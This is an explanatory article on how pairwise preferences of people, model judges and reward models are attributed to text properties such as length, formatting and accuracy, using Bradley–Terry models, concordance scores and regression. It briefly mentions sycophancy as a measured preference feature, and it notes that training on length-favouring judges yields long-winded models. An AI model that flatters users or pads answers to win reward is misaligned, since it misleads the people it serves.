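# How Human and Model Preferences Are Attributed to Text Properties Such as Length and Style

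## What does a win rate leave unexplained?

Much research on language models relies on pairwise preferences, in which a judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. A large set of these choices shows whose answers the judge tends to pick, but not why. One answer may be longer, better laid out, friendlier and more accurate than the other, and a single vote doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Attribution is the attempt to estimate how much properties of the text, such as length, formatting, tone and accuracy, had to do with the judge's choices.

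### Pairwise preferences and their judges

In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Kim and colleagues (2024) record a pairwise preference as 1 if the judge prefers text i to text j, −1 if the judge prefers text j, and 0 for a tie. Scoring each text separately, say from 1 to 7, would require a common scale, which people do not share. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked for pairwise votes on their public website because they found it difficult to set one grading standard for so many different users. A drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred.

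The judge can be a person, a model judge or a reward model. Some human judges are paid contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Other human judges are volunteers, such as visitors to Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

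A model judge is a language model prompted to say which of two texts is better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of model judges and reported that GPT-4, the strongest they tried, agreed with people in over 80% of cases. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times, because the models tended to favour whichever answer came first. Oh and colleagues leave open whether a model has preferences in the sense that a person does, and use "preference" to mean only the choice a model makes.

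Developers train a reward model on preferences to give a single text a numerical score. The model does not compare two texts directly, so the text it prefers is the one with the higher score. The distinction between reward models and model judges has become less clear, because some newer reward models first write a critique of the text and then derive a score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents this approach alongside the conventional one.

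 Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats such generative reward models and model judges as one and the same thing.

One of the two main uses of these judgements is to rank models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a public leaderboard. In a funding announcement, the company behind it says that the site has more than 5 million monthly users and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models (LMArena, 2026).

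The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect preferences, train a reward model on them, and adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This is now one of several training stages, and others use tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If the judges at this stage favour long answers, developers may well end up with a long-winded model even if they did not want one.

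### Win rates and strengths

A system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its text. A model whose answers win 120 of 200 comparisons has a win rate of 60%. The rate also depends on how the analyst treats ties. With 100 wins, 60 losses and 40 ties, it is 60% if each tie counts as half a win and 62.5% if the analyst leaves ties out.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing all their models with one fixed baseline, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the group. On a public site, models face different opponents, so a model that has faced mostly weak ones will have an inflated average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) therefore calls ranking by average win rate naive.

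The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It assigns each competitor a strength, u, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning. If i is stronger by 0.4, then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1 divided by 1.67 gives a 60% chance. The difference in strength can also be calculated from the chance of winning. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4. A difference in strength is therefore the log-odds of a win, which is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

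Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between strengths. The Arena Score on the public leaderboard is a rescaled Bradley–Terry strength. Strengths also make it possible to compare models that have never been compared directly. If model A's strength is 0.4 higher than model B's, and B's is 0.4 higher than model C's, then A's is 0.8 higher than C's, and A should win 69% of their comparisons. This works only if a chain of comparisons links all the models, and the estimates are trustworthy only if the sample of comparisons is representative.

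Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, each of which could have its own win rate, but the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 49 free numbers. Because of this simplification, it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

Leaderboards compare models, but reward models are trained on comparisons between individual texts, and a text's score is its strength. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a labeller will prefer one text to the other. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the chosen text scored 0.4 higher than the other, the penalty is 0.51; if it scored 0.4 lower, the penalty is 0.91. Any property that helps predict the labellers' choices can reduce the average penalty, so length can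 reduce it as much as accuracy can if both predict those choices equally well.

### Two models with the same win rate

Suppose that two models each face the same opponent 100 times and each win 50 comparisons. One makes fewer mistakes than the opponent but answers in two unformatted sentences. The other makes more mistakes than the opponent but writes long answers with headings and lists. The Bradley–Terry model gives both models and their opponent the same strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe a similar pair in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* to explain why a ranking might need a correction for style.

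Quite different judges could have produced this result. The table shows win rates for three invented judges, assuming for simplicity that each advantage adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a win and each disadvantage subtracts the same amount.

| Judge | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length and formatting | Terse model wins | Long-winded model wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
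| Indifferent to both | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly concerned with accuracy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |

With the balanced judge, the terse model gains 0.4 for its accuracy and loses 0.4 for its brevity, so it ties with the opponent. The indifferent judge might be choosing at random, or voting on some other property in which the models don't differ. Both judges produce the same win rate, but a developer would need different advice in each case. If length and formatting really do affect the balanced judge's choice, the terse model could reach 60% with that judge by matching the opponent's presentation, while the same change would achieve nothing with the indifferent judge.

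The tie also matters to users, because someone who wants to know the safe dose of a medicine has good reason to prefer the accurate model, wherever the other ranks on the leaderboard. The tie depends on the judge's weights, so a judge who cares more about accuracy would favor the accurate model.

### What an attribution can answer

Explaining a win rate requires describing the texts. A factor is a named, measurable property of a text, such as its word count, number of lists or factual accuracy. Style factors are those that concern presentation, including length, formatting, tone and emoji. "Quality" is too vague to be a factor, because it only restates the verdict to be explained. Some factors can be measured from the text alone, while others require something to compare it with. For example, measuring how much of an article a summary covers requires reading the article.

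Once each text has a value for each factor, an analyst can count wins to see which factors correlate with being preferred. If the longer text wins 65 pairs out of 100, length correlates with being preferred in that collection. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports feature win rates of this kind, which give the share of comparisons that an item wins when a feature favours it over its rival.

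A win rate can mislead when factors occur together. For example, a judge might ignore length and pick the more accurate text 80% of the time. If the longer text is more accurate in 75 of 100 pairs and less accurate in the other 25, it wins 60 of the 75 and 5 of the 25. That is 65 wins in all, so the judge appears to favor length despite ignoring it.

A win rate alone therefore doesn't show how much each factor adds when the others are fixed. In the example, the more accurate text wins 80% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so length adds nothing once accuracy is accounted for. With many factors, analysts use a regression to estimate all the contributions together. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports the result as the predicted change in win rate between texts on opposite sides of a feature, with the other features held constant.

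A win rate also doesn't show which factors caused the choice, that is, whether the judge would have chosen differently if only one property of the text had changed. A regression can control only for the factors that the analyst has measured. Li and colleagues concede this about their own analysis of length and formatting. In their example, an answer explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better, so the regression can attribute votes to length that were due to the explanation. A property that affects both the factor and the judgement, as the explanation does here, is called a confounder.

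Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear, less accurate or otherwise worse than shorter ones. This definition concerns what causes the judge's preference, so counting how often the longer answer won is not enough to establish the bias.

An analyst who only wants to predict the next vote can use any factor that correlates with being preferred, even one that doesn't influence votes. But a developer who wants to know whether adding headings will win more votes needs to know whether headings themselves influence votes.

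### Equal agreement for different reasons

The same problem arises when researchers test whether a model judge can stand in for people. They commonly measure percentage agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches the human one. Like the win rate, it is calculated from verdicts alone and doesn't show which factors led to them.

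Another invented example has 100 pairs. In 50 of them, one text is both longer and more accurate, and people choose it. In the other 50, the longer text is less accurate, and people choose the longer text in 25 pairs and the more accurate text in 25. A judge that always picks the more accurate text agrees with people in 75 of the 100 pairs, and so does a judge that always picks the longer text. But the two judges disagree with each other in all 50 pairs where length and accuracy conflict.

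Oh and colleagues found a milder case among real models. Two judges, Mixtral and a version of Tulu 2.5, each agreed with people on just over half of a set of summary comparisons. But their factor-level alignment, the correlation between a judge's ranking of the factors and the human ranking, was 0.24 for Mixtral and 0.51 for Tulu. Judges with similar agreement rates can therefore prioritize factors differently. This example doesn't show that either is a good substitute for a human judge, since both agreed with people only slightly more often than chance.

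*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways judges can differ. They may differ in perception, disagreeing about which text is clearer or more detailed, or in prioritization, agreeing about that but giving clarity and detail different weights. In one case, 19 model judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, although all 19 found the same answer more specific, so a better definition of "specific" would not have settled the disagreement.

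The difference between the two invented judges would matter considerably in training. A developer who used the accuracy judge would reward correct answers, while one who used the length judge would reward long ones, and the new model could easily produce answers that are long but wrong or correct but short. The 75% agreement rate doesn't show this difference, because it describes the judges only on the mixture of texts that people happened to compare.

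## How are length, style and other properties measured?

An analyst has to know how long and how accurate each text is to tell whether a judge rewards length or accuracy. Code can count words, but assessing accuracy and tone takes judgement, so those measurements need checking against human labels. Many studies combine several methods, as Oh and colleagues do in PROFILE, their framework for comparing human and model preferences.

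### Counts

Counting takes the least effort of any measurement and is the easiest to repeat. Chatbots usually write in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a hash sign at the start of a line makes a header, a hyphen or number makes a list item, and double asterisks make bold text. A program can therefore count headers by counting the lines that begin with a hash sign.

Counting rules can introduce errors. A program that counts every line starting with a hash sign as a header will also count comments in Python code. Splitting a text at its spaces gives a word count in English but not in Chinese. Language models divide text into fragments called tokens, but different models divide it differently, so token counts vary by model. For this reason, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) count characters instead in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* An analyst can catch most of these errors by counting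 a few dozen texts by hand and correcting the rule. Even an accurate count of headers doesn't show whether they helped the reader.

### Why analysts use differences

A 300-word answer is long for a question about the capital of France but short for an essay. Both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one word count from the other removes much of the prompt's influence. Subtraction also suits the Bradley–Terry model, whose predictions depend only on differences in strength, so a property that both texts have equally cannot help explain why the judge chose one of them.

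A length difference of 100 words matters more between texts of 50 and 150 words than between texts of 1,000 and 1,100. One way to account for this is to divide the difference by the combined length of the two texts, which gives 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.05 for the second.

Subtraction also cancels any constant error, such as a scoring program that rates every text 0.1 too high, but it increases random error. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Subtraction also removes information about how high or low the two scores are. If both answers are three times as long as they should be, the difference is close to zero, and the pair can't show whether the judge would have preferred a short answer.

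### Length and verbosity

Verbosity means using more words than the content needs. One 200-word answer may consist entirely of useful instructions, while another of the same length gives the same advice twice after a paragraph of pleasantries. To measure verbosity, an analyst has to decide how many words would have been enough, which depends on the question and the reader.

Borisov and colleagues make the decision in advance. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts for which a very short answer will do: 60 empty or unclear messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear, and they revised or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of extra characters:

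YapScore = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

Excess length can be measured as the number of characters a response has beyond the minimal answer. If the minimal answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra" (8 characters), then "The capital of Australia is Canberra." (37 characters) has a score of 29. Borisov and colleagues found that the median excess varied by about a factor of ten across 76 models.

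The score deliberately ignores correctness, so a wrong answer such as "Sydney" would get a perfect zero. A more serious limitation is that most of the prompts people bring to a chatbot have no agreed minimal answer. Applicants would not all agree, for example, on the shortest sufficient cover letter. ConCISE, a metric described by Borisov and colleagues, avoids this problem by having one model compress the text and another check that the meaning has survived. The more the text shrinks, the more of it was redundant. This works on any text, but the result depends on the helper model and its prompts, and each measurement takes several extra model calls.

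### Trained scorers

Fluency and coherence have no obvious unit to count, so some researchers train a model to rate them. They may train it on human ratings of many texts, or they may damage good texts, for example by shuffling the sentences, and train it to tell the damaged copies from the originals. The trained model scores each text separately, and the analyst subtracts one score from the other in each pair.

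A scorer is most reliable on texts like those it was trained on. One trained on news summaries may give a good bulleted list a low coherence score because the list lacks the connecting words common in those summaries. It may also reproduce the original raters' preferences, including a preference for long texts, in which case its "coherence" score partly measures length. Reward models are a particularly bad choice of scorer because they are trained to predict preferences, so using their scores to explain a preference is nearly circular.

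Researchers usually check a scorer by comparing its scores with human ratings of texts that were not used to develop it. A high correlation across texts of widely varying quality can be misleading, because the scorer may only separate very bad texts from decent ones. For preference research, a better test is how often the scorer ranks two answers to the same prompt in the same order as people do.

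### Checking claims one by one

Factual accuracy is hard to rate as a whole, since a reader may miss one false date in a page of true statements. Another method is to split the text into single claims and check each against a reference, such as an encyclopedia. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: the place of birth, the year, the number of prizes and their field. The last is false, because her second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores 3 out of 4, or 75%.

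The score depends on how the analyst divides the sentence into claims. If the analyst splits the claim about the field into two, one for each prize, the same sentence scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. A claim such as "she won it twice" can also lose its meaning out of context, and a claim that is missing from the reference isn't necessarily false.

Length also complicates scores based on the share of supported claims. A text with 10 claims and one error gets the same 90% score as a text with 40 claims and four errors, although the second contains four times as many mistakes and probably much more information. Analysts may therefore want both the share and the number of supported claims.

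Both steps of the method should be checked by hand. People should split a sample of texts into claims themselves, to see whether the program has missed or invented any, and then verify a sample of claims, to see whether their verdicts match the program's. Outside evidence can help a model verify claims. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, gave model judges tools such as web search and code execution, which often, though not always, improved their judgements.

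### Model annotators and Feedback Forensics

Many properties of style, such as politeness or enthusiasm, fit none of these methods well, and researchers increasingly ask a language model to label them. Arena does this for the tone of answers. The most detailed public example is a software toolkit that Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built to measure what they call the personality of models. It comes with 40 traits in five groups:

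- format, including length, bold text and emoji
- tone, including politeness, formality and enthusiasm
- engagement and sycophancy, such as complimenting the user's question
- safety and harm, such as refusing to answer
- reasoning and justification, including factual correctness, confidence and the use of examples

The traits come from earlier research, online discussions and automatic searches of preference data. The toolkit can also use Inverse Constitutional AI to find new traits in the judgements themselves, but most published results use the fixed list.

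Each trait is written as an instruction, such as "Select the response that is more polite". The annotator (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in most experiments) reads two texts and a list of these instructions, and answers each instruction with A, B, "Both" or "None", where "None" means the trait doesn't apply to the pair. The annotator compares texts because judging which of two answers is friendlier is easier than giving each a friendliness score that stays consistent over thousands of texts. But the label records only which text has more of a trait, not how much more, so one extra emoji counts as much as twenty.

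The toolkit then compares the trait labels with the judges' choices. The share of pairs in which the annotator picked a text is the trait's relevance. Among those pairs, the toolkit calculates Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 0.5 because the annotator sees the two texts in random order. They multiply kappa by relevance to get the trait's strength, which ranges from −1 to 1.

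In 7,082 of the 10,000 pairs in their Chatbot Arena data, one text had more structured formatting than the other. Voters chose that text about 62% of the time, so kappa is (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.24, and strength is 0.24 × 0.71, or 0.17. When every pair has a clear winner, strength is a concordance score, which is the share of all pairs in which the preferred text has more of the trait minus the share in which it has less.

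Multiplying kappa by the share of pairs that differ on a trait keeps rare traits from ranking first. The two texts differed in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs, and voters picked the more offensive text in about 61 of them. By kappa alone (0.74), offensiveness would be the trait that Arena voters rewarded most, but its strength after the multiplication is 0.005.

### What the toolkit found

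Findeis and colleagues applied the toolkit to three collections of human preferences. The Chatbot Arena sample has 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with votes from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly about values and controversial topics. The table gives the strength of six traits in the human votes.

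| The text… | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

Voters in all three collections tended to choose the text that the annotator had labeled more verbose. Politeness correlated with preference in MultiPref and PRISM but hardly at all in Chatbot Arena. The authors stress that these are only correlations.

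Strength can also obscure how voters chose when two texts differed in a trait. Structured formatting has almost twice the strength in Chatbot Arena as in PRISM. But when the texts differed in structure, PRISM's voters chose the more structured one about 73% of the time, compared with 62% in Chatbot Arena. Strength is lower in PRISM because only 20% of its pairs differed in structure, compared with 71% in Chatbot Arena.

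The preference for verbosity also varies with the kind of task. In an earlier version of the analysis, Findeis and colleagues divided the Arena data by topic and found that verbosity had a strength of 0.20 for songwriting and 0.16 for résumés and cover letters, but −0.03 for professional emails, where voters leaned towards the more concise text.

In MultiPref, experts' votes followed verbosity slightly less closely (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples) than those of non-experts (0.37 in both) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

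These labels probably don't measure verbosity in the strict sense, though. Gemini labelled one text "more verbose" in 96% of Arena pairs but one text "more concise" in only 47%, although the two instructions sound like opposites. The model may take "verbose" to mean "longer", which would explain the 96%, since two answers almost always differ in length. The measurement also depends on the tool. Findeis and colleagues used VibeCheck, another program for comparing texts, to score ten traits on 1,000 MultiPref pairs with the same underlying model as Feedback Forensics. The two tools agreed on the direction of eight traits. The exceptions were conciseness and verbosity; verbosity scored 0.23 in Feedback Forensics and about zero in VibeCheck.

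### Checking the annotators against people

To test the annotators, two of the toolkit's authors labelled 101 randomly chosen Arena pairs for ten traits without seeing the models' labels. For each pair, they decided whether a trait applied and, if so, which text had more of it. Findeis and colleagues then combined the two sets of labels, treating a trait as not applicable to a pair if the labellers had chosen opposite texts for that pair. The table shows how often the two people chose the same text, and how often a single vote by Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their combined choice. Each comparison counts only pairs where both sides thought the trait applied.

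| The text… | Two people | Gemini and people |
|---|---:|---:|
| is more verbose | 89% | 95% |
| has more structured formatting | 92% | 89% |
| makes more confident statements | 67% | 84% |
| is more factually correct | 90% | 64% |
| Average of all ten traits | 88% | 88% |

On average, Gemini appears to be as good as a second person, but the comparison somewhat overstates its performance because the combined labels leave out the pairs on which the people chose opposite texts. For rare traits, a percentage can also be based on three or fewer pairs.

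Gemini's labels are least reliable for factual correctness. The two people agreed with each other in 90% of cases, but Gemini agreed with them in only 64%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping only the cases where three votes were unanimous raised this to 78%, but the main experiments used single votes to save money. Gemini also tended to label a text "more factually correct" when it had labelled that text more verbose, more structured and more confident. Such texts may be more accurate, but if Gemini is partly guessing from appearance, some of the voters' apparent preference for accuracy is actually a preference for length and layout. Labelling errors like these also distort regression coefficients.

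People found it harder to decide whether a trait applied. On politeness, the two labellers agreed about this in 78% of pairs, but their kappa was only 0.09, because they would have agreed in about 76% by chance. Since relevance is half of the strength formula, this uncertainty affects the results. The check was also limited, because both labellers helped to create the toolkit and the other 30 traits had no human check of this kind.

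A later comparison, from November 2026, uses the same 101 pairs and ten traits to test Gemini 2.5 Flash and newer annotators, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model labelled every pair in both orders, and a stricter set of labels keeps only the answers that were the same both times, as Zheng and colleagues did with model judges. This precaution requires twice as many model calls and leaves fewer usable pairs.

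### When the annotator is also the judge

A different problem arises when researchers study a model judge and use the same model to label the factors, because the model's preferences can affect its labels. Suppose a judge always picks the longer text. When asked which text is more accurate, it chooses the longer one in 50 of 100 pairs and guesses at random in the other 50, choosing the longer one in 25 of them. The text labelled "more accurate" then wins 75 pairs and loses 25, a strength of 0.5, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the judge rewards accuracy when it only rewards length.

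Using different models to label the text and judge it reduces the danger but may not remove it. In MultiPref, Gemini supplied the labels and GPT-4 Turbo was the model judge. GPT-4 Turbo's choices followed formality more closely (0.17) than the human votes did (0.10 to 0.13). Formality may affect GPT-4 Turbo's choices more than people's, or the two models' criteria for formal writing may be closer to each other than to people's.

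AI annotators may also favour texts from their own model family. To test this, Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts and had both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the answers. They measured how much each model's trait strengths changed when the annotator switched from Gemini to Claude, and subtracted the average change for the GPT models, which belonged to neither annotator's family. On average, strengths fell by only 0.025 for the Gemini models and rose by 0.016 for the Claude models.

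The averages are small partly because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. On single traits, the typical change was around 0.1 and the largest was 0.54. The Gemini annotator rated Gemini 2.5 Pro much more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while the Claude annotator rated it less polite (−0.22). Some of the disagreement is unrelated to family. For example, GPT-5.1 Chat scored 0.03 for casual language with one annotator and 0.63 with the other. The authors can't tell whether an annotator favours models from its own family or just interprets a trait differently, and they recommend confirming any difference between families on a single trait with an annotator from another family. For bold text, lists and length, an analyst can avoid this problem by counting instead of using an annotator.

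## How is a preference divided among several properties?

After measuring how the two texts in each pair differ, an analyst has to estimate how strongly each difference was related to the choice. Analysts mostly use two calculations. A concordance score takes one factor at a time and counts how often the judge chose the text with more of it. Logistic regression takes all the factors together and gives each a weight. The two methods can give very different results for the same votes because factors often overlap. For example, longer texts are often more accurate.

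An invented set of 1,000 pairs of texts can illustrate both. In each pair, one text is longer, one is more accurate, and the judge picks a winner.

| | Pairs | Judge chose the longer text | Judge chose the shorter text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The longer text is more accurate | 800 | 642 | 158 |
| The shorter text is more accurate | 200 | 54 | 146 |

### The concordance score

For any one factor, a pair agrees if the judge chose the text with more of the factor and disagrees if the judge chose the text with less. If C pairs agree, D disagree and T are ties, then

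concordance score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Oh and colleagues use it in PROFILE and describe it as a variant of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree.

In the example, the longer text wins 642 + 54 = 696 pairs and loses 304, so length scores 0.39. The more accurate text wins 642 + 146 = 788 and loses 212, so accuracy scores 0.58. When there are no ties, adding 1 to a score and halving the result gives the win rate, here 69.6% and 78.8%. In a collection of Reddit summaries, Oh and colleagues report a human score of −0.167 for words that don't appear in the original post. Without ties, by the same conversion, that would mean people chose the summary with more new words about 42% of the time.

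A score can change a good deal depending on whether ties are counted. Suppose the two answers have the same number of lists in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge picks the answer with more lists in 300 of the other 400. Counting the 600 as ties gives a score of 0.2, while dropping them gives 0.5. Oh and colleagues keep such pairs when they study the texts that models write and drop them when they study models as judges. In the second case, T counts only the pairs that the judge called a tie. Strength and kappa in Feedback Forensics differ in the same way.

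Like a win rate, the score for one factor does not control for the others. On these 1,000 pairs, a judge who chose by accuracy alone would still score 0.60 for length. Any ranking of factors by concordance, including the rankings behind factor-level alignment, therefore credits some factors with the effects of others.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the log-odds of the choice as a weighted sum of the differences between the two texts:

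log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is the amount by which A exceeds B on one factor, and each w is that factor's coefficient. The computer searches for the weights that make the judge's choices most probable. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) points out that this model is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model in which each item's strength is a weighted sum of its features, since subtracting one strength from the other leaves a weighted sum of the differences. The formula has no constant term because swapping A and B should reverse the sign of the log-odds. If the analyst adds a constant, it measures the judge's preference for whichever text came first.

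This form of regression allows only two outcomes, so ties must be handled separately. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) excluded Chatbot Arena votes for "tie" and "both bad" before fitting its regression.

For the example, let A be the longer text in every pair, and code each factor as +1 if A has more of it and −1 if A has less. The longer text won 642 of 800 pairs when it was also more accurate, and the logarithm of 642/158 is 1.40. It won 54 of 200 when it was less accurate, and the logarithm of 54/146 is −0.99. This gives two equations:

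length + accuracy = 1.40

length − accuracy = −0.99

Half their sum gives a length coefficient of 0.20, and half their difference gives an accuracy coefficient of 1.20. A longer text of equal accuracy therefore has log-odds of 0.20, or a 55% chance of winning, well below the raw 69.6%. A more accurate text of equal length has a 77% chance. Most of the apparent advantage of length came from longer texts usually being more accurate.

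The 55% is uncertain. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the length coefficient runs from about 0.03 to 0.38, which corresponds to a win rate of 51% to 59%. The 55% is also an extrapolation, because no pair in the example has two equally accurate texts. The regression assumes that length adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of how much the texts differ in accuracy. A judge who ignores length except when two texts are equally accurate would violate that assumption, and we could not detect this from these data.

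### When some of the accuracy labels are wrong

So far the example has assumed perfect measurements, but accuracy labels are more error-prone than word counts. Suppose 20% of the accuracy labels are wrong at random while the lengths and votes stay the same.

The annotator now labels the shorter text as more accurate in 320 pairs, but 160 of these labels are wrong. In the mislabelled pairs, the longer text is more accurate, and the judge chose it about 80% of the time for that reason. The regression treats these choices as cases where a longer text beat a more accurate one. The longer text wins about 54% of all 320 pairs, but only 27% of the pairs in which it is actually less accurate.

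| | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concordance, correct labels | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Concordance, 20% of accuracy labels wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Coefficient, correct labels | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Coefficient, 20% of accuracy labels wrong | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Length now appears to matter more than accuracy, even though the judge has not changed. A longer text with the same labelled accuracy would win 66% of the time instead of 55%.

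This happens only when one factor is measured worse than another and the two are correlated. Length then carries information about true accuracy that the faulty label has lost, and the regression uses that information. If the longer text had been more accurate in only half of the pairs, the same labelling errors would have reduced the accuracy coefficient to 0.67 but left the length coefficient at 0.16, slightly below its correct value. Real data usually meet both conditions, so credit tends to shift to the properties that are easiest to count.

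Li, Zhou and colleagues counted words with a program and had GPT-4 Turbo list the errors in each answer. Four of them then checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the detected errors. This test was fairly generous, since the checkers could already see the labels they were judging. In the check of Feedback Forensics, agreement on factual correctness was 64%, which suggests that an error rate of 20% is not extreme.

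If the errors are random and their rate is known, the analyst can correct for them. The analyst can estimate the rate from a hand-labelled sample. In the example, an analyst who knows the error rate is 20% can work back from the 320 pairs, some of them mislabelled, to the original 200, and then to the original coefficients. The correction fails if the errors depend on length, as Gemini's errors about factual correctness may have.

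### Correlated factors

Even with perfect labels, a regression needs pairs in which the factors conflict. The example has 200 such pairs out of 1,000. Suppose there were only 20, with the longer text more accurate in the other 980 and the same judge choosing. If the longer text wins 5 of the 20, the coefficients are 0.15 for length and 1.25 for accuracy. If it wins 6, they are 0.28 and 1.12, so one vote almost doubles the estimated effect of length. The coefficients add up to 1.40 in both cases because the other 980 pairs determine their sum. If the longer text were more accurate in all 1,000 pairs, any two coefficients with the right sum would fit equally well, and the regression could not divide the preference between length and accuracy.

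Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general bound on the error in the estimated score differences. The bound is inversely proportional to a quantity they call connectivity. When the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least, which in the example is "longer but less accurate". For the coded differences, it is 0.4 with 200 conflicting pairs and 0.04 with 20, so the bound is ten times larger with 20 pairs.

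Analysts can respond by collecting more of the scarce pairs or by not trying to separate the factors. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, chose not to separate the effects of two features, one for answers that match views the user states and one for answers that match views the user only implies. The estimates for the two tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.3, the strongest among their features. They judged that the individual effects might be unreliable, so they reported only the combined effect. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, advise choosing features that overlap little but are diverse enough to cover what people mean by a good answer. This is hard in practice, and their own list includes both "readability" and "easy-to-understand".

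### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian regression starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients that the analyst chooses in advance. It combines the prior with the votes to produce an updated distribution, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability for a coefficient.

Sharma and colleagues fitted such a model to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, coded −1, 0 or +1. The prior was a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric, so before any votes were counted, each feature was as likely to hurt an answer as to help it. They used a separate set of pairs to choose the prior's scale, which is the average size of a coefficient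 under the prior. They chose 0.01, and a coefficient of that size moves a win rate from 50% to 50.25%. Li, Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of prior for 29 properties, with a scale of 0.1, which corresponds to a move from 50% to 52.5%.

A narrow prior pulls coefficients towards zero, but the pull weakens as the amount of data grows. With a scale of 0.1, the most probable coefficients in the worked example are 0.17 for length and 1.16 for accuracy, close to the ordinary estimates. With a scale of 0.01, they are 0 and 0.79, so the small but real effect of length disappears. With 15,000 pairs in the same proportions, the narrower prior would give 0.18 and 1.17.

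The prior therefore affects comparisons between studies. Sharma and colleagues found that no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but a study with a wider prior could report larger effects for similar judges. The direction and order of the effects are safer to compare than their size, though the order can also change. In Sharma and colleagues' checks, matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but whether it came first depended on the set-up.

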